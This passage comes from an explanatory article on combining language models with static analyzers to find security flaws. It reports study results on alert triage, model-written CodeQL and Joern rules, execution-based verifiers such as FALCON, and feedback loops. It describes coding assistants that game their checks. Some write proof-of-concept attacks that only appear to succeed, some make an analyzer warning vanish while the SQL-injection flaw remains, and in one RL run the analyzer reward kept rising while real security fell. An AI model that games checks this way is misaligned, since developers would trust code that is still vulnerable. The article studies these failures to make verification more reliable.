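Since k can't be more than 1, the combined recall can't exceed the analyzer's. For example, an ordinary analyzer raises no alert for the shop's `show_order` page, which shows any customer's order to anyone. The judge then has no alert to sort, so the flaw gets through even if the judge would have detected it.

Sorting can still raise precision considerably. If CodeQL performed as it did on the GPT-4o programs, then among 1,000 programs, 50 of them vulnerable, it would flag 17 of the vulnerable ones and about 105 safe ones. A judge that kept every true alert and dismissed 90% of the false ones would raise precision from 14% to 62%, but the 33 vulnerable programs that CodeQL missed would still get through.

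Xiong and Zhang asked models to sort the four analyzers' pooled alerts on the OWASP Benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, cut the share of safe programs flagged from 98.3% to 6.3% when it ran in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search and edit a repository. This figure means little without the share of true alerts that the model dismissed, because a judge that dismissed every alert would reduce it to zero.

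They provide that figure for a sample of 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, of which a reviewer considered 31 false. The published percentages correspond to these counts (some runs didn't produce all 50 verdicts):

| Judge | False alarms dismissed | True alerts dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
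| Claude Sonnet 4 in Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | 18 of 28 | 5 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, single prompt | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

(OpenHands and Aider are other programs for running coding agents.)

The abstract highlights GPT-5's 93.3% success at identifying false alarms, but GPT-5 also dismissed two-thirds of the true alerts. If the analyzer's recall were 34%, filtering its alerts this way would lower recall to 11%.

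Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent did much better on 50 newer alerts from C and C++ projects. It dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms and only one of 28 true alerts, while the same model given a single prompt dismissed eight of the false alarms. Most of this gain came from being able to open other files and work over several turns. The fixes for these flaws date from 2026, after the model's training data ends, so it can't have memorized them.

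In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested ways to separate real bugs from false alarms. They used 433 alerts from an analyzer at the Chinese technology company Tencent, 328 of them false. The alerts concerned three common kinds of bug, such as division by zero, and not only security flaws. The best method combined a language model with a check of whether the program could ever follow the path in the alert. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, while keeping recall high.

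Developers at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alert, so reading all 433 would take 72 to 144 hours. The most expensive method in the study would cost about $52 for the same alerts, at $0.12 each. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) reports cutting Semgrep's false alarms from 225 to 20.

### Rules written by a model

New rules can raise the analyzer's own recall, which sorting its findings cannot do. In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write CodeQL queries from published flaws in Java projects. For each flaw, the model received the public description and the code before and after the fix. A program ran the model's query on both versions and returned the errors, and the model could revise the query up to ten times.

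A query succeeded if it reported a path through the repaired code in the old version and no such path in the new one. The system produced a successful query for 94 of 176 flaws (53%). A query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average.

QLCoder's queries had 80% recall on 130 flaws that could also be tested with CodeQL's standard rules, which had 20%. This comparison strongly favors QLCoder, because it wrote each query from the flaw that the query then had to find. Its queries are more useful for checking that an old mistake doesn't return, or for finding the same mistake elsewhere. One of them led the researchers to two previously unknown bugs in other projects.

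Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns*, ran a fairer test of their system, MoCQ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote rules for the analyzer Joern from 212 known flaws, and the researchers tested the rules on 343 flaws in other projects:

| Rules | Flaws found | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the model | 269 | 78% | 197 | 58% |
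| Written by experts | 222 | 65% | 184 | 55% |
| Combined | 292 | 85% | 229 | 56% |

The model's rules found more flaws than the experts' at about the same precision, and the combined set found the most. The combined set (last row) is close to an "either" rule, but not exactly one, because for three of the 12 kinds of flaw it raised fewer false alarms than the model's rules alone. That can't happen if a team just pools the alerts.

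Writing the rules cost an average of $36 per kind of flaw, and they run without a model. Better rules could not have caught 46 of the 74 flaws that the model's rules missed, because of gaps in Joern's representation of the program, such as function calls whose target it couldn't determine.

A model can also work inside the analyzer. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) describes a tool in which an ordinary program analysis follows the code step by step and a model labels each value in plain language, such as "file path from user". If an operation expects a safe path and receives a value with this label, the tool raises an alert. The analysis ensures that the model doesn't skip any code the analysis can reach, and the model can infer from an unfamiliar library function's name what the function does.

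On a dataset of known flaws and their fixes, the tool had 87% precision and 88% accuracy. It also found 15 potential new flaws in 103 popular Python projects, and developers had confirmed nine. The largest scan took about 14 hours and cost an estimated $3.19 in model usage.

### Confirming a finding by running the code

If a test attack on `find_orders` returns other customers' orders, an alert about SQL injection there is almost certainly real. If the attack fails, a different one might still work, so a team that drops every unconfirmed finding will also drop some real flaws.

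Some flaws are hard to reproduce. *Antiproof* (2026), a system that writes detectors and working attacks, has trouble when a test needs special hardware or a login through another company's service.

A model can also write an attack that only appears to work. It might define its own vulnerable copy of `find_orders` and attack that, or print the stolen data itself. *PoC-Gym* (2026) tested model-written attacks on 20 published Java flaws and found that many looked successful when run but weren't correct. To catch these, the researchers checked whether the program had run the code known to contain the flaw.

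Le and colleagues built similar checks into FALCON, their system for testing assistant-written code. One model writes short attack scripts, called probes, that don't specify an expected result. FALCON rejects probes that replace the target function or perform the dangerous operation themselves. It runs the rest in an isolated environment and records what the program does. A verifier then checks for crashes, applies 21 fixed tests for signs of a successful attack, and sends unclear cases to a model judge.

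They compared this verifier with other filters on CWEval:

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 72% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the record of a run | 99.8% | 24% |
| Full verifier, with GPT-5.2 for unclear cases | 99.8% | 2.7% |

Judging one recorded run is easier than predicting everything a program might do, and the full verifier cost about a fourteenth as much as having GPT-5.2 read the code. But the benchmark supplied the inputs for this test. In ordinary use, a model must first find a successful attack, so FALCON's recall on new code will be lower than 99.8%. If every probe fails the checks, FALCON reports that it has no evidence and doesn't call the program secure.

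### Should the judge start from the analyzer's report?

OpenAI and companies that sell analyzers disagree about how a model should search for flaws. In OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026), published in March, the company explains why its security agent doesn't begin with an analyzer's alerts. (SAST, static application security testing, is the industry's term for static analysis.) It gives three reasons:

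1. A list of alerts may lead the agent to spend too much time where the analyzer has already looked.
2. Alerts contain assumptions, such as which functions make data safe, and the agent may accept them without checking.
3. If the agent starts from alerts, it's harder for OpenAI to measure what the agent can find by itself.

Only the first two are reasons to expect worse results for customers.

OpenAI also argues that the hardest flaws usually aren't about where data goes. Suppose a website checks a web address against a list of approved patterns, decodes special characters in it, and then sends the visitor there. An analyzer can trace the address through all three steps, but it is harder to determine whether decoding can make an address that passed the check dangerous. The web framework Express had a published flaw of this general kind in 2024. Other flaws, such as missing authorization in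 `show_order`, may involve no dangerous operation for an analyzer to trace data to.

Codex Security first studies the repository and writes a threat model, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is exposed. The team can edit the threat model, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. The agent then scans the project one commit (a saved set of changes) at a time, as OpenAI's *Codex Security* explains.

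When the agent finds a suspicious check, it can extract the few lines involved and test them with many generated inputs. It can also write the conditions as a formula and have a solver look for an input that breaks the check. Where possible, it tries the attack in an isolated environment before reporting the flaw. OpenAI considers a complete working attack the best evidence.

The post includes no measurements of whether starting from alerts makes the agent worse. Yang and colleagues studied a different question. They ran GPT-5.6-Sol in two OpenAI tools, and the model found fewer flaws when running in Codex Security than in the general coding tool. Stricter validation could be one reason, but they didn't test that.

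In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) give better evidence on OpenAI's second reason. They showed models C and C++ functions along with notes from an analyzer, some of which they had falsified. A false assurance was a note that wrongly listed a safety check as present, and a false alarm was one that wrongly listed a check as missing.

DeepSeek's chat model detected 11 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable functions when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. The drop was 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. So giving a judge an analyzer's alerts seems less risky than giving it the analyzer's claims that code is safe. The study didn't test whether a model treats the absence of an alert as an assurance.

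Telling models to be skeptical didn't reliably help. Asking them to verify each note in a separate step, then showing them which notes had failed the check, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and could be due to chance.

A small preliminary experiment by Liu and Gao also supports OpenAI's concern about narrowing. DeepSeek's chat model correctly judged both the vulnerable and repaired versions in 10 of 30 pairs without notes and 11 with them. When the notes were written as a checklist, it got only five or six pairs right, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

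Veracode's *Managing LLM Code Security at Scale with Hybrid SAST* argues for keeping analyzers. An analyzer applies the same rules every time, so repeated scans give the same result, and an auditor can trace each alert to a rule and a line. It is also cheap enough to run on every change. Veracode accepts that models are better at finding missing authorization checks and recommends using both.

The argument about repeatability is strong, given how much model reports vary between runs, but the argument about recall is weaker. Veracode says that models miss cross-site scripting and log injection, and cites pass rates of 15% and 12%. But those figures measure how often models wrote safe code in its own benchmark, not how well they find these flaws in existing code. Veracode also says that static analyzers like its own verify every path from user input to a database query, though an analyzer can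 miss paths through libraries whose behavior it doesn't model.

Tal and colleagues at Snyk also recommend using models and analyzers together because the two found different problems. Their benchmark treats the findings of Snyk's own analyzer as the correct answers, which gives that analyzer a score of 100% by definition.

All of these companies have a commercial interest. OpenAI makes Codex Security, and Veracode and Snyk sell static analysis. Veracode had also just announced a partnership with a company that sells a model-based scanner. The two positions are more compatible than they seem. OpenAI says analyzers are very good at finding known patterns at scale, and objects only to using their reports as the agent's starting point. A team can avoid that by running the analyzer and the judge separately and then comparing their findings.

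### GitHub's checks on agent code

GitHub has used several filters together on code from its Copilot coding agent since October 2025. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* lists four checks:

- CodeQL looks for vulnerabilities in the new code.
- A dependency check compares any newly added outside packages with GitHub's database of known flaws.
- Secret scanning looks for passwords, keys and similar data.
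- A model reviews the code for quality problems.

If any of the checks finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request. This works like an "either" rule, except the alert goes to the agent first. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary edit instead of taking up a developer's time, provided the edit doesn't break anything.

The checks are free. Administrators can turn them off individually, and GitHub suggests turning off CodeQL if it takes too long on a large project. In June 2026, GitHub extended the first three checks to code from other companies' agents. The announcement doesn't mention the model review.

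None of these announcements gives a catch rate. GitHub says the checks have prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025. It doesn't say how many pull requests they covered, how many flaws got through, or how many of the agent's repairs worked. The number could mean that the filters work well, that agents rarely write flaws the filters can detect, or that the filters miss most flaws.

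### When the warning disappears but the flaw stays

In a repair loop like GitHub's, the assistant revises its code until the filter has no more objections, which doesn't necessarily mean that the code is safe. Suppose the filter is the simple Semgrep rule that looks for strings joined with a plus sign. An assistant could satisfy it by rewriting the query in `find_orders` like this:

```python
query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{customer}' AND product = '{product}'"
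```

The plus signs are gone, but the database receives the same text as before, so the attack still works. The assistant can do this unintentionally by changing the code until the rule no longer matches.

In November 2026, Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways to give analyzer alerts to an assistant. Their own methods run Semgrep after each line the model writes. When Semgrep raises an alert, one method, Steering, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore advice that conflicts with the task. Another method, Comment, puts the warning in a code comment.

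They compared these with FDSP, in which the model uses Bandit's report to propose and apply fixes to a finished program, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes its own program without an analyzer. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, where analyzers tend to raise alerts. The last column gives output tokens relative to ordinary generation.

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and secure | Works, no alerts | Tokens |
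| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 12 points, but the share that worked and triggered no analyzer alerts rose by 47. A team that measured success with the same analyzers would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Self-Refine did almost as well without an analyzer, so much of the gain may come from giving the model another pass over the code. Steering used far fewer tokens than Self-Refine but didn't save time, because running Semgrep after every line made generation almost ten times slower than normal.

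The security labels are also uncertain. They come from GPT-5.1, and when two experts labeled 50 of the programs, they agreed on only 33.

The other two models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family, showed no significant improvement with any method on any benchmark. To see why, Lunghi and colleagues classified what happened after each rule interrupted a program during Steering. These are the main outcomes across all three benchmarks:

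| Model | Cases | Flaw fixed | Alert gone, program still insecure | Program broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 354 | 64 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 320 | 15 | 20 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 106 | 1 | 9 | 24 |

In most of the remaining cases, the alert stayed or the original program was already secure. The fourth column may overstate how often a model hid a flaw, because it includes programs where the model fixed the reported problem but left an unrelated one.

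The models did best when a fix needed only a small substitution, such as replacing one XML library with a safer one. The Qwen models often broke the program when they had to restructure it. Even DeepSeek did badly on BaxBench, where a common alert conflicts with the task. With Steering, the share of its applications that were successfully attacked fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked fell from 66% to 48%. Some applications were harder to attack only because nobody could reach them. The share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 39% to 29%.

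### Feedback from successful attacks

An assistant can't pass a filter like FALCON just by changing how the code looks, because the filter runs the code. When a probe succeeds, FALCON returns the attack, the record of the run and the reason the result counts as a violation. For the f-string version of `find_orders`, it could show the assistant that a search by dana returned someone else's orders.

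Le and colleagues compared this with three other kinds of feedback in October 2026. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for CWEval's tasks and revised them over five rounds. The first column below shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of programs that each filter classified as secure. The second shows the change in the share that passed the hidden tests of function and security.

| Feedback | Secure according to the filter | Working and secure in hidden tests |
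| --- | --- | --- |
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model judge reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Model-written tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, the share of working, secure programs rose from 61% to 87%. CodeQL's feedback led to a small gain, while the judge approved more programs without the programs getting better. Running the code isn't enough by itself, since the tests with expected results did that too. For those tests, a model had to predict the correct result of each attack, and a wrong prediction could lead the assistant to damage good code.

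The same problem can arise when developers use a filter's verdicts to train a model. In another experiment, Le and colleagues rewarded small Qwen models for code that worked and that a security filter approved. The 7-billion-parameter model's share of working, secure answers reached 57% when the filter was an analyzer and 69% when it was FALCON. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the analyzer, the reward from the analyzer kept rising while performance on the hidden tests eventually fell.

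FALCON's gains were much smaller on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 changes to full Python repositories. Averaged over three coding agents, the share of GPT-5.4's changes that met the benchmark's security standard rose from 20% to 25% after up to five rounds of feedback. The share that met its standard for working code rose from 69% to 71%, so the repairs didn't make the code less functional overall. The three other models gained three to five percentage points on security.
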